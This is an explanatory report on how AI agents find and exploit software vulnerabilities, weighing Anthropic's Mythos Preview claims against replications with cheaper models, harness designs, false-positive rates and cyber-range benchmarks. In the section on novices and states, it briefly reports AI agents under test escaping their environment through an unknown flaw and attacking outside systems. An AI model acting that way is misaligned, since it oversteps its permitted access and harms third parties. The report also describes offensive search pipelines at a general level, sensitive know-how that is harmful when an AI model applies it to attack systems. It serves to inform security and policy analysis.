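# Do frontier AI models change who can find and exploit software vulnerabilities?

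## How vulnerabilities are found, and what is in dispute

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Almost all large programs contain vulnerabilities, and some remain in widely used code for decades. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them has been the work of a fairly small number of specialists. Automated tools narrow the search, but the specialists have had to check by hand whether suspicious code is dangerous.

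Language models have begun to take over that work. An agent is a language model that plans and acts in a loop, using tools such as a terminal, a debugger or a code search. By October 2025, agents were finding, confirming and repairing real flaws without human help, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities. How much difference the newest and most expensive models make, and to whom, is still in dispute.

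### One flaw, from target to installed fix

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe how their group at Arizona State University used AI agents to help find and repair a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The flaw had been there for four years, in the code that lets a server treat several network cards as one. Its CVE record, the public entry for a disclosed vulnerability, is numbered CVE-2026-31419.

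Linux is a hard target. It has more than 30 million lines of code, thousands of developers review each other's changes, and Google's testing tool syzkaller has run against it continuously since 2016. The flaw escaped this review and testing because it depends on timing. When the kernel sends a packet through every network card in the group, it checks a list to see whether it has reached the last card. If another task adds a card to the list at the wrong moment, the kernel frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 identified the functions that send the packet and add the card, then directed the testing tool at them until the kernel crashed.

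A crash alone does not confirm a vulnerability. The crash report showed where the memory error occurred but not why, and nobody could reproduce the crash reliably. The agent suggested that the collision was the cause and wrote a test program to check. It succeeded after several hours and many failed attempts, with no manual effort. The fix took one line of code. The group also needed a working exploit to win a $10,000 reward from kernelCTF, Google's bounty program for Linux exploits. The agent spent two days failing to overcome one obstacle, until a human expert supplied the missing idea.

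Finding a flaw in somebody else's software is the first step in a longer process. The finder reports it privately to the maintainers, who triage the report (decide whether the flaw is real and how serious it is), then write, test and release a fix. Every operator of the software then has to install the fix. Each of these stages can go wrong. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. They cite another which found that, in companies, a patch for client software (programs that run on users' own computers) can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

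Attackers can exploit a flaw before or after a fix is released. Before then, the flaw is a zero-day, which the software's maker either does not know about or has not yet repaired. Older research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that attacks on zero-days lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Once a fix is released, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is public but still exploitable on every machine that has not been updated. The glossary to *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the terms the same way. N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days because the fix shows attackers where to look. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. Faster discovery therefore matters mostly for zero-days, while faster exploit-writing matters a great deal for N-days, because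 those flaws are already known and attackers have to exploit them before people install the updates.

People who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days before they publish the details. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to makers, allows 120. These periods rest on the assumption that a second person is unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. One estimate put the yearly rate of rediscovery at about 5.7%. But the assumption is becoming less reliable. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used by many websites, within six weeks, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

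### Fuzzers, analysers and auditors

Before language models, people looking for vulnerabilities had several imperfect tools. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on randomly varied inputs and watches for crashes. Most modern fuzzers are guided by coverage, which means they favor inputs that reach code they have not yet run. They can test enormous numbers of inputs, but they miss flaws that need an unusual combination of circumstances. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a library many services use to decode video, five million times without catching the problem. The fault appeared only when a single video frame had far more parts than any real video has. The Linux flaw went undetected for a related reason. The collision produced no new coverage until it happened, so coverage data gave no signal to keep testing there.

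A static analyser examines code without running it, for example by tracing where data from an outsider can flow. It has to allow for behaviour that never occurs in practice, so it reports many false positives, or flaws that are not real. Symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs needed to reach each path through a program, is precise but does not scale to large systems.

Human auditors can compare what code does with what its author meant, but there are too few of them to read everything. Bajaj and colleagues give an example from XNU, the kernel under Apple's operating systems. According to a comment, the program should reuse a memory buffer if it was large enough, but the line below reused it when it was too small. Anyone who checked the code against the comment could see the mistake, whereas a fuzzer would have needed a purpose-built test to hit it. The flaw shipped in September 2023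 and stayed until March 2026.

Proof and triage stayed manual because the tools produced candidate flaws but could not assess them. Someone had to work out whether an outsider could reach the suspicious code and whether the system's other defences would stop an attack. Even experts can get this wrong if they only read the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that the researchers might have dismissed from the source code alone, expecting a standard protection to block it. Only a working exploit showed that the protection was missing there.

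Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that are reported. A tool that reports 100 flaws, of which 60 are real, in code that holds 200, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%. Nobody knows the recall of any method on real software, because nobody has the full list of flaws, so researchers test with planted flaws or old ones. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the finalists' systems detected 86% of the planted flaws in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Precision was still poor at that time when a model worked alone. In May 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's model o3, without other tools, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, and got roughly fifty false leads for one real result. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by Irregular, a firm that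 tests models for the large AI developers, reports both the contest results and Heelan's.

### How an agent searches

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, who were testing the company's own model, describe a simple search loop. It runs inside a harness, the software that selects what the model examines, gives it tools, and checks and sorts its findings.

The harness first puts the program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet access. The model then scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet or checks passwords gets a 5. The harness starts many agents in parallel, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-scoring files. Giving each agent its own file keeps them from reporting the same bug hundreds of times. Running many agents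 or attempts over the same code and pooling what they find is called fan-out.

Each agent reads its file and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adds debugging output where needed, and revises or drops the hypothesis. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. AddressSanitizer, a conventional tool that uses no AI, can independently confirm memory errors. It adds checks to a program and halts it at the first illegal memory access, so a flaw that the model only imagined will not trigger it. With the tool's help, Opus 4.6 sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports, all of which described real bugs.

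Another agent reviews each report and drops bugs that are real but would matter to almost nobody. Before contacting any maintainer, Anthropic sends the most severe of the remaining bugs to professional human triagers, who reproduce each one, reassess its severity and check whether a fix already exists.

| Step | What the harness contributes | What the model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the files | Orders the work by score | Judges where flaws are likely |
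| Form a hypothesis | Supplies the code and search tools | Almost everything |
| Run the program | Supplies a safe place to run it, and a debugger | Designs the test and interprets the result |
| Detect a crash | Everything: the detector is ordinary software | Nothing |
| Confirm the flaw | Passes the report to a fresh agent, then to people | Weighs whether the flaw matters |
| Remove duplicates | Gives each agent different code | Can compare reports that look alike |
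| Report | Holds back whatever failed the checks | Drafts the explanation, often with a fix |

The division of work between the model and its harness varies. In one of the Arizona group's searches, a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something readable, was accidentally not running. The agent used a cruder tool and still found problems, so the model made up for a broken harness. More often, the harness helps the model. Bajaj and colleagues found that agents did best in a structured sequence of steps with testing at the end, and worse when asked to find a flaw in one go.

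Confirming that a suspected vulnerability is real becomes the weak point when the search extends beyond memory errors. In a logic flaw, such as a login page that admits people it should not, the program does what its code instructs and doesn't crash. Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no near-perfect check for these flaws and must rely on the model's own judgement and on people to confirm them.

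A result about one part of the work is weak evidence about the rest. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code that someone has already picked out is far easier than finding it unaided among thousands of files. Further tasks are proving that the flaw is real, building an exploit, and writing a fix that removes the cause without breaking the software. Lbath and colleagues grade discovery, validation, patching and the checking of patches separately, and find the two repair tasks the least measured. Claude models did most of the sorting behind those grades, and two authors then reviewed every entry.

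### The announcement of 7 April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. It reported that the model had found thousands of severe zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits without human steering. It argued that such abilities would soon spread to people who would misuse them, and that defenders needed a head start. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing: eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

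In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it moved the members into a verification programme with three tiers of access, open to security professionals who qualify.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of its documents so that anyone could later confirm it had held them at the time. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the model, which would be priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. (Tokens are the word fragments used to measure a model's use.) The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first independent test within a week. In *Our evaluation of Claude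 Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI judged the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and added that the field had already been improving fast.

The main objection came from a competitor, AISLE, which sells its own system for finding and fixing flaws. Writing for the company in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort argues that the value lies in the system and the security expertise built into it. He supports this with a test in which small open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, analysed the showcase flaws after someone had isolated the relevant code. In his view, a buyer can make up for a weaker model by running cheap models over all the code.

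In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong public evidence of a jump in the ability to write exploits but was unsure about the ability to find vulnerabilities. Glasswing members reported far more vulnerabilities, but the project also paid for far more searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (2026), Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, tried to separate the effects of the harness and the model using data from Firefox. Its monthly security fixes rose from about 25 to about 65 once Mozilla had a harness with Opus 4.6, and to 423 in April with Mythos Preview. Wiblin concludes that both the harness and the model contributed. The numbers are consistent with that, but spending was not held constant, so it is unclear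 how many vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 would have found with April's budget.

### What would count as a step change

People on both sides of this dispute tend to confuse three questions. The first is how much AI speeds up the work. The second is how much the models differ in performance when they work as agents with the same tools. The third is whether a well-funded actor gains anything from the best model that it could not get by running an older one more times.

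The clearest arguments are about whether security will depend on how much each side spends. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that it will, based on AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must carry an attack through many steps. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $12,500 with Mythos Preview, and the models were still making progress when the budget ran out. If larger budgets keep producing progress, a defender will have to spend more on searching than the attacker does. The programmer antirez replied the same month that the proof-of-work analogy fails because repeated runs of one model explore the same few lines of thought and eventually stop finding anything new, after which the limit is the model's intelligence.

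The essay and antirez disagree about *p*, the chance that one run of an older model finds a particular flaw. The essay assumes that *p* is small but above zero, while antirez assumes that it is zero for the subtlest flaws. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is one in a thousand, 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance of success. Carlini and colleagues paid under $20,000 for a thousand runs over the operating system OpenBSD, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost less than $60,000. If *p* is one in a million, the same chance of success takes three million runs and up to $60 million. If *p* is zero, more runs don't help. In practice, the formula overstates the benefit of repeated runs, because copies of one model share blind spots and so are not independent. It also leaves out the work of sorting through the false reports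 that every extra run adds.

A step change is a gain that existing models could not have delivered with more money, time or attempts. To test for one, an experimenter would give the old and new models the same harness and the same targets, preferably flaws that could not be in either model's training data, and then raise the old model's budget well beyond the new one's. If the old model catches up at ten times the price, the new one has only made the work cheaper. If the old model's results level off below the new one's, the gain is a step change, at least up to the budget tried, since a larger budget might still close the gap. A comparison at equal budgets measures the models' efficiency but cannot show whether there is a step change.

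The term "step-change" is often used more loosely. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, calls Mythos Preview a "step-change" in exploit development. A wide gap in scores is good evidence for that looser claim, but whether the model meets the stricter definition depends on what older models can do with many more tries. The answer may also differ by task, since a model could be irreplaceable for building exploits but only convenient for finding flaws.

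### Novices, professionals and states

AI's effect may also differ by attacker, because attackers lack different things. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) sorted them into highly capable states, skilled groups with some limits on their resources, and people with few skills and little money. The middle category includes less powerful states, companies that sell intrusion tools to governments, and organised crime.

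The NCSC's forecasts have held up less well than its categories. In 2025 it judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. But Lbath and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

Novices mainly lack skill, so an agent that can do the whole job would help them more than a chatbot whose advice they cannot carry out. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) set out to measure how access to AI affects what people below expert level can do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reports that participants in an earlier RAND study mostly struggled even with AI help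 and showed no statistically significant gain. It found that the agents of April 2026 had made such work much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit by morning. This anecdote points the same way, but those were professional engineers at the company that built the model, very different from the NCSC's opportunists.

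Skilled professionals, whether they attack or defend software, can already find and exploit vulnerabilities but lack time. A model that is only cheaper or faster still helps them a good deal because it lets one expert cover code that would have needed a team, but a high rate of false positives cancels this benefit.

A state-level team has experts and can pay for a very large number of parallel model runs. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that compute can be used both to train more capable models and to get better results from a model on complex cyber tasks. A saving that greatly improves a novice's prospects might be negligible in such a team's budget. The team gains something new from newer models only where older models' results stop improving with more compute, or where speed decides the outcome, as in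 the days between the release of a fix and its installation.

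## Recognising a flaw when shown it, and finding it unaided

Outsiders who wanted to check Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview had only a few published flaws to examine, and most of the argument was about two of them. One let an attacker take over a FreeBSD machine that shares files over a network. The other let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, a related operating system known for its security.

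The FreeBSD flaw is a standard mistake. A function copies a credential from a network packet into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the credential fits. Someone who knows this type of error and is looking at the right few lines can see it without knowing much about the rest of the system.

The OpenBSD flaw is harder to see because it depends on three facts, none of which does any damage alone. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the code keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has acknowledged receiving. It checks where each acknowledged range ends but not where it starts. Under one condition, it deletes the only gap on the list and then tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which crashes the machine. An unchecked starting point can meet that condition, which looks impossible because it requires a single number to be below one value and above a larger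 one. The numbers are 32 bits long and wrap round to zero, and the code compares them wrongly when they are very far apart, which an unchecked starting point allows.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability in the program, with no description of either flaw. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed.

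### Eight small models and one function

On the day of the announcement, Fort published AISLE's test of eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. For the FreeBSD flaw, each model received only the function that contained it and was told that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the packet. Each model had one call, with no tools and no way to run the code. All eight identified the overflow, which was the criterion for success. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

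For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort again supplied the relevant code, with a hint to consider wraparound, and graded each answer by how much of the reasoning it recovered. GPT-OSS-120b recovered all of it and proposed essentially the fix OpenBSD had adopted. DeepSeek R1 considered wraparound but dismissed it. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, but it described the OpenBSD code as "robust".

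The third test used a short Java program from a public set of security exercises. The program seems to put a visitor's input straight into a database query, which would be dangerous, but it discards the input and uses a constant, so the right answer is that nobody can exploit the code as it stands. Fort tried more than 25 models on it, and larger models did not do much better. Three of the small open-weight models got it right, while every version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and most of Anthropic's older models got it wrong. GPT-OSS-120b, the best of the eight on OpenBSD, also got it wrong.

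| Model | Saw the FreeBSD flaw | Cleared the repaired FreeBSD code | OpenBSD grade | Java test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ | Wrong |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− | Right |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ | Wrong |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− | Right |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ | Wrong |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C | Right |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D | Wrong |
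| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F | Right in 3 of 4 runs |

Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work. The rankings vary widely from test to test, but they are based on little evidence. Each OpenBSD grade comes from one call, so some of the differences may be luck. The Java test is a single snippet, which Fort thinks large models had almost certainly seen in training. Fort first ran that test in May 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

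Fort acknowledges the larger limitation, which is that the models were given the right function, often with a hint, so their scores are an upper bound on how they would do in an unaided search. Fort replies that a well-designed harness narrows the search in the same way. This is partly true, because a harness can split a codebase into functions and note where each one's data comes from. But it can't determine in advance that wraparound is the error to consider in one function and not in the next. It would have to prompt the model about wraparound and every other type of error in every function, then sort through all the answers.

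### The same function after the repair

It was hard to tell the models' correct reports from false ones. Shortly after Fort's post, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version and published the results on 9 April. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The most common argument in these false reports was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length is stored as a type of number that cannot be negative.

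A program that answered "vulnerable" to every question would also have scored the original eight out of eight. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the same verdict on both versions in every run, so nobody could tell from their verdicts whether the flaw was there. Their explanations of the original flaw were still correct, but a person checking them would have had to check the wrong explanations too.

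GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to get every run right on both versions. But three runs without a false alarm are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that raised a false alarm half the time would still have a one in eight chance of getting that result.

### How false alarms add up

False alarms are a bigger problem when real flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a model examines each function once and catches every flaw. Its recall is perfect, but its precision depends on how often it also flags the 9,990 sound functions.

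| False-positive rate | False alarms | Reports to check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | About 6,660 | About 6,670 | 0.15% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 110 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 20 | 50% |

The first row uses the rate from Fort's repaired function. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each report would need about 1,100 hours, more than half a working year, to check them all and would find 10 flaws. At a rate of 1%, the reviewer would finish in about 18 hours, but ten out of every eleven reports would still be wrong.

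A rate of 67% is too pessimistic for ordinary code. A freshly repaired function is unusually hard to recognise as safe, because it differs from the original only in the added check and still has everything that made the original suspicious, such as data from the network and a small block of memory. Most functions in a large program lack these features. Estimating the rate for a real search would require running the models on a random sample of sound functions, which neither Fort nor the critics did.

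Later checks can raise precision. In Anthropic's own results, reviewers confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 findings from Mythos, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Those results come from a whole process, not from the model alone. Echo, a software security company that compiled the figures, warns that the 1,900 were probably not a random selection. About 21,000 other findings had no published accuracy figure and may have been weaker candidates.

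### Whole files instead of functions

In *Needles and haystacks* (17 April 2026), Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, describes a test that gave models less help. It tested three flagship models (Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two it describes as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. In the first round, it received the entire file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. In the second, it received only the flawed function. For full marks, a model had to name the right function as its main finding and explain the whole mechanism.

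No model earned full marks on a whole file. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the wrong function all eight times. Qwen mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 put the right function first in two runs out of eight. Opus 4.6 reported it in seven, but always after something else, so Semgrep's scoring counted those answers as secondary. That is a reasonable standard for a tool that gives one answer, but a harness that checks every candidate would have checked the right function in all seven runs.

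The models did much better in the second round than Semgrep suggests in its summary, which says that none of them found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". When shown the FreeBSD function, each of the three flagship models recognised the nature of the flaw in all eight runs. They missed full marks because these also required the size of the overflow, but by Fort's standard all 24 runs succeeded. Qwen recognised the flaw in seven runs. DeepSeek did far worse, though Semgrep's text and tables give different counts of its wrong answers.

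The OpenBSD function was still hard. Opus 4.6 and Qwen each explained the whole flaw once in eight runs, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini never did. DeepSeek named all the parts twice, but one of those times it concluded that the code was safe. The models most often missed the wraparound, which they mentioned in only 4 of the 40 runs. Fort's prompt had told the models to consider wraparound. Semgrep's objection to the AISLE test is therefore sound for this flaw, since the hint supplied the step that unaided models usually miss. The objection is much weaker for the FreeBSD flaw, which the flagship models found when given only the function.

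Semgrep's test also differed from Anthropic's search. It gave the models more help than Mythos Preview had by naming the file, but it allowed only eight attempts, far fewer than Mythos Preview had. A model that finds the flaw in one attempt out of ten on average would still miss it in all eight about 43% of the time. The whole-file results therefore show that the models could not easily find the OpenBSD flaw, but they do not show that Opus 4.6 would have missed it in a longer search.

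### Harnesses that narrow the search

AISLE had already moved beyond single functions. Three days before Semgrep's post, Fort's *System Over Model* described a simple pipeline that sends every file in a codebase through the same steps, without running the code. A cheap model first writes a security briefing on the file. A second call looks for flaws, guided by examples of common memory errors. Further calls challenge each finding over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and a last call accepts or rejects it.

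Fort first tested whether models could find a flaw unaided on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. The models did not know which function to examine. Six models had three runs each, and the flaw was among the findings left after triage in 13 of the 18 runs. On the repaired file, the models wrongly reported the same flaw in only one of 18 runs.

Three models took part in both of Fort's tests on repaired code, so their results give a rough idea of the pipeline's effect. They raised four false alarms in nine runs on the bare function and only one in the pipeline, but their detections of the real flaw fell from nine out of nine to six. Some of that loss may come from the longer file, and some from triage, which can reject true findings along with false ones. Fort's count of false alarms covers only reports of this one flaw, so a run that reported other, nonexistent flaws in the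 repaired file would still have passed.

AISLE then ran the pipeline with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model, on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived triage. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores with coding assistants, and some were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for the file-sharing code confirmed one bug, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model use. These results are good evidence that a very cheap model can find new bugs without anyone choosing which files to check.

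Fort's scan is weaker evidence about the two showcase flaws, in FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Fort argues that the FreeBSD result would be the same in a scan of any directory, because the pipeline examines each file separately. That may hold for the model's findings on the file, but a reviewer would then have to pick the flaw out of hundreds of other findings, and Fort did not test whether it would have ranked near the top. In OpenBSD, Fort reported new candidate flaws but did not claim to have found the old one. The pipeline also reliably detected only a handful of 15 known flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

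In an outside replication, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran AISLE's code on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Its author sells a course on building such pipelines. At first, neither model's run reported the showcase flaw. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw, but its triage votes were split and the pipeline dropped it. These misses were mostly bad luck. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived triage in 11 of 14 further attempts.

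Repeating the runs did not solve the problem of false alarms. The pipeline had accepted 30 findings from Gemma's first run as valid. The author read all 30 and found only one real defect, which was unrelated to the showcase flaw. An added step, in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, cut the 30 findings to five, which still needed checking by hand. When the author put the showcase flaw through this step separately, it passed all five times.

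*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how Vidoc Security, which sells an AI security product, recovered both flaws with models that anyone could buy. The company gave the relevant file to an open-source coding agent. The model chose how to divide the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece and could read the rest of the code. A run succeeded if it identified the same root cause. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's examples in FFmpeg or in the encryption library wolfSSL. The company did not publish a count of the other findings, which matters because the FreeBSD file alone was divided into 42 pieces, each examined by an agent looking for flaws.

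In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, published at the end of April, Niels Provos reported another recovery of the OpenBSD flaw. Provos had added the faulty code himself in 1998. In IronCurtain, his open-source harness, one agent directs the investigation without reading the code. It uses a shared journal to decide which specialised agent should work next, and each new agent starts from that journal. A run on a medium-sized codebase cost about $30 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6.

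Provos ran an early version of the IronCurtain harness on the old OpenBSD code. An agent running Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, but the harness could not start an OpenBSD machine to confirm it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it reproduced the crash on a real system. So a cheaper model did recognise the subtle flaw, but only the reading was autonomous, and Provos already knew what the flaw was. He does not say exactly how much code the agent received or how many attempts were made. He did not try IronCurtain on the FreeBSD flaw. In later runs, it found previously unknown flaws in other software, including an 18-year-old one that the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found without manual steering.

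### What the model adds and what the harness adds

The clearest evidence that the harness matters is how the same model, Opus 4.6, performed on the OpenBSD flaw under different setups. Given the whole file and a plain request, it failed in all eight runs. Given only the relevant function, it explained the flaw completely in one of eight runs. When it divided the file itself and sent an agent to each piece, it succeeded in all three runs. However, three runs is a small sample, and the tests used different scoring.

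The model matters too, because a harness can break a hard question into easier ones but a model still has to answer each of them. In Vidoc Security's test, GPT-5.4 had the same harness as Opus 4.6 and failed all three times on OpenBSD. Provos, who argues that finding flaws is "an orchestration problem", also reports that a small version of Qwen 3.5 could not run IronCurtain at all.

AISLE later measured this on a larger scale in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten cheap models in the same harness on 95 known flaws. Each model received the files that contained a flaw but no description of it. An answer counted only if it identified the same code, cause, attack conditions and impact as the known flaw. A stronger model graded the answers blind. After four passes, the weakest model had found 38 of the flaws and the best 65. The median model found 31% of the flaws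 in C, the language of both showcase examples. Cheap models can therefore recognise many real flaws when given whole files, but they still miss most of those in C, which is widely used in operating systems.

Even these figures probably overstate the models' ability. AISLE's AI systems had discovered all 95 flaws, so the test excludes any flaw those systems could not find. The descriptions were also already public and may have been in the models' training data. The models produced between three and four findings for each flaw they recovered, even though every task contained a real flaw. In a full codebase, most files would contain none, so the models would produce more findings per recovered flaw. Simecek and colleagues say they did not measure false-positive rates or searches of whole codebases.

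A better model may help most with sorting real flaws from false reports. Cloudflare, which used Mythos Preview inside its own harnesses, found that pointing a general coding agent at a codebase did not work well. But Mythos Preview's reports were less hedged, had clearer steps for reproducing the flaw, and took less work to accept or dismiss. Epoch AI similarly judged from the public evidence that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false positives and better priorities. This is partly because Mythos Preview can often confirm a flaw by writing a working exploit for it. Reducing false positives could matter more than finding more flaws. In the base-rate example, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% gives the reviewer 90 fewer wrong reports, even if the model finds no extra flaws.

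The April exchange left the size of that advantage unclear, because nobody gave Mythos Preview and the other models the same task. Semgrep later included Mythos in a test of a different kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that Mythos had good precision but ranked 15th out of 17 on recall, and that an open-weight model beat it on both. But Mythos ran inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep graded its answers differently from those of the other models.

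No one ran an older model through Anthropic's procedure on OpenBSD about a thousand times, without telling it which file to check, and counted every false report. Opus 4.6 costs a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so this experiment would cost less than $4,000 if it used as many tokens as Anthropic's $20,000 search.

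## How far apart the leading models are in agentic tests

Agentic tests give several models the same task under the same rules, which allows the comparison that the April exchange lacked. The newest tests show wide gaps between models released only months apart. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models compromised the simulated network without human help in every run that finished. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the range AISI used in April, and AISI planted no route through it, so the two models found attack paths that its builders had not intended.

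Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not complete Zero Energy either, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published a week later. Mythos 5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts on Doing Life, an easier new range with basic defences such as real-time antivirus, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*.

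Irregular, working with OpenAI, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. FrontierCyber asks an agent to break into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware that contains no planted flaw. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with many stages, and the Atomic Challenges each test a single skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
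|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a gap far too wide to be luck. The results by difficulty tier are less informative. Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite tier has only seven challenges, so a model that could solve a quarter of such challenges would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

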